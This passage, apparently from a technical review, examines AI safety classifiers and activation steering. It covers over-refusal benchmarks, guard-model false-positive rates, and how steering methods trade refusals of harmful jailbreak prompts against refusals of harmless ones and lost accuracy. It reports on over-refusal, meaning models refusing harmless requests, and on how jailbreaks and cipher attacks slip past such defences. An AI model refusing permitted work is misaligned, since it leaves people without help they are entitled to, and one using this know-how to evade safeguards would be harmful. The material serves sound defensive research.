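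Exam questions leave less doubt about intent. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 26.05% of the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the knowledge to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry. In support, they found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer questions in both sets when robustness against attacks was held constant. In preliminary experiments, they reduced false positives by finding categories of harmless content that an earlier classifier had refused too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining.

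Some refusals of harmless requests follow directly from the policy. The input classifier's prompt instructs it to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message contains, because attackers use these to hide requests. The classifier would therefore be correct under the policy to flag a hobbyist teaching the model an invented language, even though the request is harmless. A more accurate classifier would still flag it, so the operator would have to change the rule to prevent the refusal.

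Classifiers also flag harmless legal questions. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) includes a test with 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, such as whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a particular article of law. One general classifier with no training for the task flagged 85 of them (36%), and another flagged 215 (90%). Both were baselines for a new guard model, so their rates show how many harmless questions a classifier can flag when it reacts to keywords, and are not typical of trained guards.

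All these figures are refusal rates by subject, so they do not give the rate for biologists or security researchers as a group. That rate also depends on how much of the group's work touches the forbidden subject.

### Benchmarks of alarming but harmless prompts

Researchers study over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but are not. XSTest, the oldest of the three main sets, has 250 safe prompts that people wrote using words common in unsafe requests, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "kill" in a question about ending a computer process. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts written by language models.

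Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, argue that XSTest has become too easy for recent models and that OR-Bench lacks variety and quality control. They generated 16,000 harder prompts in 44 categories as follows:

1. A language model extracts people, places, objects and concepts from known harmful prompts and links them in a graph.
2. A second model, the generator, uses the graph to write a prompt that looks harmful but is not.
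3. A third model, the discriminator, judges whether the prompt is really unsafe. The generator uses its feedback in the next attempt.
4. Several other models try to answer the prompt. It stays in the set only if at least one of them refuses.
5. A final model checks that the prompt is harmless despite its appearance.

Human annotators then selected 1,100 prompts for the test set. The same models refused an average of 6.2% of prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1% in XSTest and 40.5% in FalseReject. The FalseReject figure is high partly because step 4 removes every prompt that all the models answer. It measures how models handle difficult cases, so it is not an estimate of how often they refuse in ordinary use.

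Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the test prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%, and gave a useful response to 99.7% if partial answers that avoided the risky content are counted. The annotators kept prompts that a model could answer safely given enough context, so many have both a harmless and a harmful reading. A chat model can answer the harmless reading and explain its concern about the other, but a gate on the prompt must either pass or flag the whole prompt.

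Researchers designed these benchmarks for chat models. They are harder to use on a separate gate, because a refusal may come from the gate or from the model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts both, but also gives the refusal rate without any safeguard. On 100 harmless prompts, the unprotected model refused 8%. With an 8-billion-parameter guard model, 26% went unanswered (95% interval 18% to 35%). The guard therefore added about 18 percentage points, but it may have flagged up to 26 prompts, because it could also have flagged some that the model would have refused anyway. On 400 OR-Bench prompts, the guarded system left 35% unanswered.

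Adding more safeguards increases refusals of harmless requests. Six other defences, tested on the same 100 prompts, had refusal rates between 8% and 39%, counting the model's own refusals. For 56% of the prompts, at least one of the six led to a refusal. An operator who stacks defences therefore needs to measure refusals across the whole system, because the combined rate may be too high even if each defence's rate is tolerable.

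Researchers can also separate the two sources by making the gate's refusals recognisable. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many refusals come from the guardrail. Each of its gates returns one fixed sentence when it flags a prompt and otherwise forwards the prompt unchanged.

XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject mainly test gates that screen prompts. To measure false positives for a gate that screens answers, researchers must first generate answers, so the result depends on the model that writes them. A gate with a narrow purpose also needs its own test. A chemical weapons classifier could allow every XSTest prompt about killing a computer process and still block a quarter of difficult but harmless chemistry questions.

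### Comparisons of guard models in 2026

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The company worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. It ran each guard on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. It reported recall and specificity, the share of harmless prompts that a guard passes (100% minus the false-positive rate).

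No guard was best for every purpose, because some caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis recommends high specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, and high recall for medical tools and child safety. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma depend partly on the company's wording, because these guards take their rules at run time and the company wrote the policies. Its policy for ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories that the model's developers advertise. The company scored only prompts, so the comparison has no false-positive rates for answers.

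The table shows the share of harmless prompts in the NotInject set that each guard wrongly flagged, according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). These prompts contain words typical of prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. LLaDA-Guard is the paper's new model.

| Guard model | Prompts with one trigger word | Prompts with three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
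| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.88% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.65% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |

The percentages and counts in the paper imply 113 prompts in each column, so 0.88% is a single prompt. The two Llama Guards differ by only two prompts, which is too few to rank them. Granite's false flags rise from two to twelve, which is stronger evidence that several suspicious words together can trigger a flag on a harmless prompt.

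A guard can also avoid false positives by flagging very little. ShieldGemma's clean record on NotInject is less impressive given its weak detection of harm on *TRACE*, where its F1 for final responses is 50.4 for the small version and 57.9 for the large one. In that benchmark, 45% of the final responses are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have a precision of 45%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 62. Llama Guard 4 barely exceeds this, at 62.9. The best guard, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard, reaches 86.1. An F1 near 62 could come from a guard that blocks almost everything or from one that makes a moderate number of both kinds of error, so an operator also needs the false-positive rate.

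Arbiter, the guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, has a high F1 on XSTest (95.6) but wrongly flags 12 of the 250 safe prompts, a false-positive rate of 4.8%. That is almost 100 times the 0.050% rate in Anthropic's shadow trial. The two rates cannot be used to rank the systems, because XSTest's prompts were chosen to cause errors and Arbiter checks for many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's gate checks for a few.

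### Training the model to avoid borderline answers

Most work on false refusals tries to improve the classifier. Ball and Haupt instead change the model that writes the answers. Their method, Boundary Guidance, dates from October 2025 and builds on their result that a gate does worst on answers that score close to its threshold. Developers sometimes train a model to be flagged less often, but this can teach it to write answers that score just below the threshold, where the classifier makes many mistakes in both directions. Boundary Guidance rewards distance from the threshold on either side:

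R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |s(x, y) − 0.5|

Here 0.5 is the threshold for the classifier's score s, and u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. An answer that scores 0.45 earns 0.05 from the second term, and one that scores 0.05 earns 0.45. A plainly harmful answer that scores 0.95 also earns 0.45, on the assumption that the gate will reliably catch it.

Ball and Haupt trained four small and medium-sized models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions, with Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. During training, each model wrote several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm made the higher-reward answers more likely. GPT-4.1 then graded the output of the whole system, gate included, for helpfulness from 1 to 4 and for harmfulness from 0 to 3. A blocked answer automatically got 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness.

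| Model | Harmfulness, all prompts | Helpfulness, all prompts | Change in helpfulness, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | 2.13 → 2.26 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | 2.72 → 2.75 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | 2.63 → 2.66 | +0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | 2.77 → 2.71 | +0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. The evidence on false refusals is weaker, because Ball and Haupt scored helpfulness and did not count refusals of harmless prompts. The three larger models became slightly more helpful on harmless prompts. The largest gain was 0.11, the same as if about 4% of harmless prompts had gone from a refusal to a good answer and nothing else had changed. The smallest model became less helpful on harmless prompts, and its overall gain came from the other prompts.

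Ball and Haupt also tried the reward without the helpfulness term. The larger models did about as well as before, but the smallest began to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity. The reward also allows it, since a refusal is clearly harmless and so earns nearly the full half point. Weak classifiers caused a similar problem for Qwen2.5-7B, whose helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 when ShieldGemma-2B replaced Llama Guard 2.

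Another variant rewarded low scores on harmless prompts and high scores on harmful ones, so that the model would answer harmful prompts in a way that was easy to catch. The gate then blocked far more answers (305 instead of 33 for Qwen2.5-14B), but it also missed enough of the new harmful answers to raise that model's harmfulness from 0.14 to 0.27. A model that learns to be openly harmful on some prompts also depends more on its gate, and would be more dangerous if the gate failed or an operator removed it. The standard reward carries some of this risk too.

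The gains in helpfulness also depend on which model grades the answers. When Ball and Haupt used Gemini 2.5 Flash to regrade the four models trained without the helpfulness term, harmfulness still fell for all four, but only Qwen2.5-14B became more helpful, and the other three became less helpful. They ran each training setup only once and did not test what happens when an operator later replaces the classifier. The method is also likely to fail where the classifier is confidently wrong, because training then rewards harmful answers that the gate passes.

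### Comparing a prompt with two fixed answers

Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026), try to reduce false positives without training either a classifier or the protected model. Their method checks the prompt by looking at gradients. A gradient gives, for each of the model's parameters, how a small change in that parameter would affect the probability of a chosen answer. An earlier method, GradSafe, uses the fact that harmful prompts produce similar gradients when paired with the answer "Sure". Chiniya and colleagues add a second answer, "Sorry":

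1. Pair ten harmful and ten harmless example prompts with each answer and compute the gradients.
2. Keep the groups of parameters where gradients from harmful prompts resemble each other much more than they resemble those from harmless prompts.
3. For a new prompt, compute the gradients for both answers and measure how closely each points in the same direction as the harmful examples.
4. Flag the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds.
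5. After a flag, begin the answer with words such as "Sorry, I can't" and let the model continue.

Step 5 guarantees only the opening words, since the model writes the rest. It also usually turns a false positive into a false refusal. On three older open models, the check added about 15 milliseconds to the time before the first token, which was 80 to 101 milliseconds without it. Computing gradients also takes extra memory, and only an operator with access to the model's parameters can use the check.

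Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe at comparable recall on ToxicChat, XSTest and AdvBench. But AdvBench contains no harmless prompts, so a gate cannot produce a false positive on it. The published precision and recall imply the following counts for the other two datasets.

| | GradSafe | Gradient-Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest: harmless prompts flagged (of 250) | 32 | 15 |
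| XSTest: harmful prompts missed (of 200) | 10 | 18 |
| ToxicChat: harmless prompts flagged (of 4,717) | 79 | 129 |
| ToxicChat: harmful prompts missed (of 366) | 123 | 100 |

The claimed reduction in false positives holds on XSTest, where they fell by 53%, but the number of missed harmful prompts nearly doubled. On ToxicChat, the method raised false positives by 63% and missed fewer harmful prompts. On both datasets one type of error fell as the other rose, so moving GradSafe's threshold might have produced some of the change. F1 rose from 90.1 to 91.7 on XSTest and fell from 70.6 to 69.9 on ToxicChat.

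The paper's false-positive percentages are also lower than the usual definition would give. On XSTest, it reports 7.11% for GradSafe and 3.33% for the new method, which match the counts only if the denominator is all 450 prompts, including the harmful ones. Dividing by the 250 harmless prompts gives 12.8% and 6.0%. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* selects the thresholds that maximise F1 on ToxicChat and XSTest, the same datasets it uses for evaluation, so an operator who had to choose thresholds before seeing the traffic would probably get somewhat worse results. The method refused more harmless requests than GradSafe did on ToxicChat, which is the better guide to everyday use because it consists of real user prompts.

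## How activation steering works and what it costs

Activation steering changes a model's activations as it generates text, without changing its weights or prompt. Like a probe, it requires access to the model's internals. It takes little computation, often one vector addition per token. Its main drawbacks are that the steered model refuses more harmless requests and gives more wrong answers.

### Finding a refusal direction

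Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In that paper, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed that researchers could make several models refuse more or less often by changing their activations along one direction. The usual way to find such a direction has four steps:

1. Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model.
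2. Record the activations at one layer for the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins.
3. Average the activations in each set.
4. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the steering vector v.

During generation, the software replaces each activation vector h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards refusal and a negative α pushes it away. The size of α sets how far.

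Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 2) and (6, 4), with a mean of (5, 3), and two harmless prompts have activations (0, 1) and (2, −1), with a mean of (1, 0). The difference between the means is v = (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), so α is the distance the activation moves.

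We find how far an activation lies along the refusal direction by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the unit vector and adding the results. The harmful mean lies at 5.8 and the harmless mean at 0.8. Suppose the model refuses anything above 4. The table shows what happens to three new prompts when α = 2.

| Prompt | Activation | Position before | Steered activation | Position after | Result |
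|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful request | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (3.6, 2.2) | 4.2 | Now refused |
| How to kill a computer process | (2.5, 0.5) | 2.3 | (4.1, 1.7) | 4.3 | Now refused |
| How to bake bread | (1, 0) | 0.8 | (2.6, 1.2) | 2.8 | Still answered |

Steering moves every prompt by exactly 2, regardless of its content. For refusals, this has the same effect as lowering the model's refusal boundary from 4 to 2, so it brings the same trade-off as a stricter gate threshold.

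Adding a constant vector can also make a model worse at arithmetic, which a stricter gate cannot do. The model still answers the question about bread, but its later layers now receive (2.6, 1.2) instead of (1, 0), which changes everything they compute from that input.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured both side effects, using a slightly different vector: the average activation for prompts the model refuses minus the average for prompts it answers. Steering Llama-3.1-8B by a constant amount along this vector stopped every jailbreak in the test. But the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 81% to 65%. On Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 79% to zero.

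The effect of α depends on the length of v and the usual size of the activations at that layer, so values of α from different experiments are not comparable, and operators have to tune α for each model.

### Turning up a single feature

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, November 2024) is an early and detailed account of these costs. It describes steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that is now well out of date, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from the list. The one used in the paper had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

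To find features linked to refusal, the researchers asked the model for instructions for a Molotov cocktail and identified the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They amplified each feature separately on 250 test prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts. They then clamped that feature, fixing its value at a constant c for every token.

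Clamping is a form of the same equation. If zᵢ is the feature's natural value and dᵢ is the direction that the autoencoder associates with it, and if the reconstruction step is linear, as is usual, the result is

h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping a feature at a high value raises it more when it is less active to begin with. If the feature has a value of 6 on a prompt that the model was about to refuse and 0 on a harmless one, clamping it at 10 raises it by 4 on the first prompt and by 10 on the harmless one.

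O'Brien and colleagues compared two clamp values against a system prompt that told the model to be responsible. Wild Guard, like XSTest, contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

| | No change | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
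| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model's test scores fell because it gave more wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers to the knowledge and mathematics questions. On MMLU, it had a strong tendency to pick option C. When the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead of the refusal feature, accuracy could fall even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

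Part of the harm came from the choice of feature. Without steering, the refusal rate on Wild Guard was 52 points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. Clamping the chosen feature at 12 narrowed this gap to 28 points. Clamping the runner-up feature at 12 widened it to 60, with 79.1% of unsafe and 19.5% of safe prompts refused. The runner-up still lowered accuracy, to 57.5% on MMLU and 76.9% on GSM8K, but offered a better trade-off than the chosen feature.

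The damage can also grow sharply with a small increase in steering strength. On Llama 3.1 8B, clamping one feature at 2.0 left GSM8K accuracy at 76.6%, close to the original 78.9%. Accuracy fell to 60.7% at 2.5 and 7.1% at 3.0. An operator who sets the strength just below the point where accuracy drops sharply has little margin for error if real prompts differ from the test prompts.

Weaker steering was enough against automatically optimised strings of text appended to a prompt. Clamping two features at 5 cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8% to 8.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than five points and GSM8K accuracy did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these attacks work by suppressing refusal features, which clamping directly prevents. Attacks written and refined by another language model required a clamp of 12 to cut their success rate from 91% to 10%, and that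 clamp caused all the damage shown in the last column of the table.

### Steering only when a detector fires

The obvious remedy is to leave harmless prompts alone. In conditional steering, the equation gains a switch:

h' = h + g(x) · αv

Here g(x) is 1 if a detector classifies the prompt x as harmful and 0 if not. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the classifier released with the Wild Guard data as the detector. When the classifier passes a safe prompt, the model gives the same answer it would give without steering, so the remaining side effects depend on how often the classifier is wrong.

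Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and its errors are unrelated to how the model responds. Clamping at 12 only after a flag would then produce refusals on about 92% of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and 9% of safe ones, compared with 96% and 68% when clamping on every prompt. This would keep most of the increase in refusals of unsafe prompts while avoiding most of the increase for safe ones. But the operator would have to run a safety classifier on every prompt, as with a gate.

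Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoid the separate model by reading the protected model's own activations, as a probe does. Their method, CAST, works as follows:

1. Use example prompts to find an activation pattern typical of the harmful ones.
2. Search for the layer and the similarity threshold that best separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones.
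3. Measure how similar a new prompt's activations are to the pattern at that layer.
4. Add the refusal vector if the similarity crosses the threshold. Otherwise change nothing.

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, ran CAST on two open models as a comparison for a method of their own.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | With CAST | Qwen2.5-7B | With CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful JailbreakBench prompts refused | 93.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
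| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 93.6% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 74.6% | 0.4% | 82.9% | 1.1% |

For Llama, the search selected layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25, and with those settings the detector classified many mathematics problems as harmful. Sheng and colleagues saw the same failure in their own runs, where GSM8K accuracy was zero on all three models they tested.

Both groups were promoting rival methods, and Lee and colleagues might well have set the detector up better. Still, both ran into the same problem, and a standard check for over-refusal would hardly have revealed it. XSTest's alarming-sounding questions cannot show that a detector fires on arithmetic, so an operator who looked only at that test would have seen a loss of four to six points.

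### A push that shrinks on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, has no on-off switch. It replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔh

λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix. The aim is for Δh to be close to zero when h comes from a harmless prompt and close to the refusal vector r when it comes from a harmful one. Sheng and colleagues compute Δ in three steps:

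1. Collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions along which they have almost no component. These directions make up the null space.
2. Build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space.
3. Use regression on harmful prompts to find a second matrix that turns what P keeps into r. Δ is this matrix multiplied by P.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose that all harmless activations lie on the horizontal axis, like (1, 0) and (3, 0), and that a typical harmful one is (2, 4). P deletes the first number and keeps the second. To turn (0, 4) into r = (0.8, 0.6), the regression has to multiply the second number by (0.2, 0.15). The resulting pushes at full strength are:

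| Prompt | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Typical harmful | (2, 4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Disguised harmful | (3, 2) | (0.4, 0.3) |

The second number works as a classifier score. The method separates harmful from harmless prompts by making the push proportional to this score, without a threshold. A harmful prompt whose activations stayed entirely within the ordinary range would get no push.

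Activations from harmless prompts have some component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the smallest components as the null space. Steering therefore still pushes harmless prompts slightly. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions.

| | Jailbreaks that failed | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
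|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Constant push | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |

On Gemma-2-9B, steering raised the share of failed jailbreaks from 24.7% to 98.2% and lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 82.0% to 79.2%. The weakest result was on Llama-3.1-8B, where 63% of attacks that hid the request in a cipher failed, up from none without steering. A cipher may keep activations closer to the ordinary range, which would weaken the steering.

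These are the best combined results among the methods Sheng and colleagues compared. They come from tests on variations of the same 100 questions, and the researchers acknowledge that the method is untested on reasoning models and larger models.

### A separate direction for each kind of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses Refuse-Llama, a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers trained to write a special token before each answer. The token marks either a normal response or a refusal for one of five reasons: the request is unsafe, incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, or it treats the model as a person.

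For each kind, Alagharu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for prompts of that kind. They kept only the largest numbers in each resulting vector, so that steering towards one kind of refusal would disturb the others less. A new prompt then goes through three steps:

1. A linear probe at layer 18 classifies the prompt as harmful or harmless, using the threshold that maximises the Youden index.
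2. The software checks which of the five refusal tokens the model finds most likely and selects the matching vector.
3. At every new token, the software adds the vector if the probe's verdict was "harmful" and subtracts it if the verdict was "harmless".

Subtracting the vector lets the method reduce false refusals while increasing justified ones. The table includes Llama 3 8B Instruct without steering for comparison.

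| | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refuse-Llama | Refuse-Llama, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, average | 29.4% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 8.4% | 28.0% | 3.6% |
| Harmful prompts refused, average | 66.8% | 65.2% | 79.4% |
| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 77.4% | 20.5% | 44.6% |

Steering improved both averages by about 14 percentage points. But before steering, Refuse-Llama refused far fewer of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak than the standard model did, and steering closed less than half of that gap.

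This probe's errors also matter more than CAST's. When CAST misses a harmful prompt, the model responds as it would without steering, but when this probe misses one, the software subtracts the refusal vector and makes the model more likely to comply than it would be without steering.

Alagharu and colleagues report that steering had almost no effect on general ability, with average accuracy falling from 55.24% to 55.22%. On three of the six measures, the steered and unsteered scores were identical to two decimal places. However, the software they used normally scores multiple-choice tests without asking the model to write an answer. Because the steering applies to newly written tokens, it may barely have been applied during these tests. If so, the tests provide little evidence about how steering affects the quality of longer answers.

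### Steering towards a constructive answer

Most of these methods only change how often a model refuses, but Kwon and colleagues' ALTSTEER adds an explanation or a safer suggestion to the refusal.

The method needs two vectors. To get the refusal vector, Kwon and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Because both groups are harmful, the difference should reflect refusal rather than subject matter. To get the alternative vector, they had the model refuse the same requests in two styles, first with a reason and a safe suggestion, then with only a bare sentence. They subtracted the second style's average from the first's, then removed the part of the resulting vector that points along the refusal vector. For example, if the refusal vector were (2, 0) and the alternative vector (3, 4), (0, 4) would remain.

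The trigger is the average similarity, across all layers, between the prompt's activations and the refusal vector. Steering starts if the average is above zero. The strengths then change as the answer grows. For token i of at most T:

refusal strength = r₀(1 − √(i/T))
alternative strength = a₀(1 + √(i/T))

For Llama-3.1-8B, r₀ is 1.5, a₀ is 1.0 and T is 512. The refusal push therefore starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128 and reaches zero at token 512. The other push starts at 1.0 and rises to 1.5 and 2.0 at the same two tokens, so the answer begins as a refusal and changes into advice.

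On Llama, the trigger fired on 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. With an overall accuracy of 89.5%, this implies a false-positive rate of about 2%. That rate would be high for a gate that blocks requests, but ALTSTEER did little to worsen the model's performance on harmless ones. The model answered 93.6% of harmless XSTest prompts both with and without ALTSTEER, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.3%.

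The results on harmful prompts are mixed. The table combines the four test sets.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | With ALTSTEER | Qwen2.5-7B | With ALTSTEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that offered an alternative | 24.5% | 74.6% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Share of those alternatives that were unsafe | 8.6% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| Answers with a safe alternative | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |

With steering, Llama gave far more safe alternatives, but also more unsafe ones. About 2% of all its answers contained an unsafe alternative before steering and about 13% after it (the product of the first two rows). Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time and gained nothing. The refusal push limits the problem. When Kwon and colleagues used the alternative vector alone on Llama, 24.9% of the alternatives were unsafe.

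ALTSTEER also does not make the model refuse more. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate went from 93.5% to 92.3%. This is because the trigger measures whether the model already leans towards refusal, not whether the request is harmful. A jailbreak that removes that leaning may also keep the trigger from firing. ALTSTEER is therefore better suited to improving refusals a model would have given anyway than to stopping attacks.

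Kwon and colleagues accept that detecting a poor refusal and having a model rewrite it may produce better text. That takes a second round of generation, which ALTSTEER avoids.

### Steering against false refusals

A negative α can make an overcautious model more helpful. Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) developed SCANS for this purpose in *Nothing in Excess*. SCANS steers the layers that most influence refusal, either towards refusal or away from it depending on the prompt. They report that it reduced false refusals by an average of 24.7% on XSTest and 26.3% on OKTest, another set of harmless prompts with alarming words.

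Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, use ablation instead, which removes a direction from the activations altogether. They first extract a vector associated with false refusals. If u is that vector scaled to length 1, ablation computes

h' = h − (h · u)u

With u = (0.8, 0.6), ablation moves the earlier question about killing a computer process from (2.5, 0.5) to (0.66, −0.88), reducing its component along u from 2.3 to zero. Ablation subtracts whatever component each prompt has, whereas subtracting a fixed amount would leave some prompts with too much of it and push others below zero.

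Ablation treats every prompt alike, so it needs no detector while the model runs, but the vector itself has to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If justified and mistaken refusals share a direction, removing it weakens both. Wang and colleagues report fewer false refusals with no loss of safety or general ability. Sheng and colleagues adapted the method for the opposite purpose, to defend against jailbreaks, and the results varied by model. The share of harmless XSTest prompts answered fell from 92.4% to 62.0% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 82.0% to 87.6% on Gemma-2-9B.

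### Why the same push works on one model and breaks another

These differences between models come from both the architecture and the training that follows it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem separated the two in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026). They started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B that had not been trained for chat, and taught each to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers that first reason about safety, and by ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then steered all nine resulting models with h' = h + αv.

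Architecture had the clearest effect on the cost. The table shows the Llama models' accuracy on 200 MMLU questions.

| α | Example answers | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. Steering barely changed the Gemma models' accuracy, but its effect on the Qwen model's accuracy depended on which layers the researchers steered.

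How much steering improved safety depended on how the model was trained. Nguyen and colleagues compared steering at the layers where the refusal direction was largest with steering at the layers that had the most causal influence on refusal. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering at the first set of layers cut successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the second. In the Gemma model trained on plain examples, the reductions were 8.0 and 4.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the test had only 250 prompts. Steering at the first set of layers was also more effective on Qwen, but it ruined the model's accuracy.

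Before any steering, training with ORPO led to the fewest successful attacks on Gemma but also to many false refusals. Steering that model away from refusal cut its false refusals on XSTest from 31.2% to 20.4% and raised successful attacks only marginally. Editing a single attention head (one of the small units that move information between tokens) is more precise, but it did not work reliably in any model the researchers tried it on, and it sent one Llama model into repetitive loops.

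Each training method also changed the refusal direction. In an extreme case, Alagharu and colleagues found that their five vectors for Refuse-Llama had almost nothing in common with vectors computed the same way from the model it was trained from. The cosine similarities were between −0.01 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they transferred a combined version of the vectors to Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals of harmful prompts rose by less than one percentage point. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to recompute the vectors, choose the layer and strength again, and repeat the tests on harmless prompts.

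## Gating and steering tested side by side

Most papers test only a gate or only a steering method, and they use different models, attacks and thresholds, so comparing their results reveals little. A fair comparison tests both defences on the same model and prompts, after tuning them to intervene on the same share of harmless answers.

### Early comparisons

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, compared a steering method called PPLM with drawing several texts and keeping the best. They used GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, and their main tests concerned topic and sentiment, not safety. PPLM changes the activations that the model has stored for earlier tokens, which affect every token it writes afterwards. For each new token, the method works as follows:

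1. A small classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the wanted property.
2. The software computes a gradient, which gives the change in the stored activations that would raise this estimate fastest.
3. It moves the activations a small way in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, with a penalty for straying far from the original model's next-token probabilities.
4. The model draws the next token using the changed activations.

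The same classifier can also rank finished texts, so the researchers could test each use separately and then both together. Human annotators judged the results and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| | On topic | Right sentiment | Fluency (topic test) | Fluency (sentiment test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.60 | 3.54 |
| Best of several draws | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| Steering, one draw | 46.9% | 39.6% | 3.39 | 2.79 |
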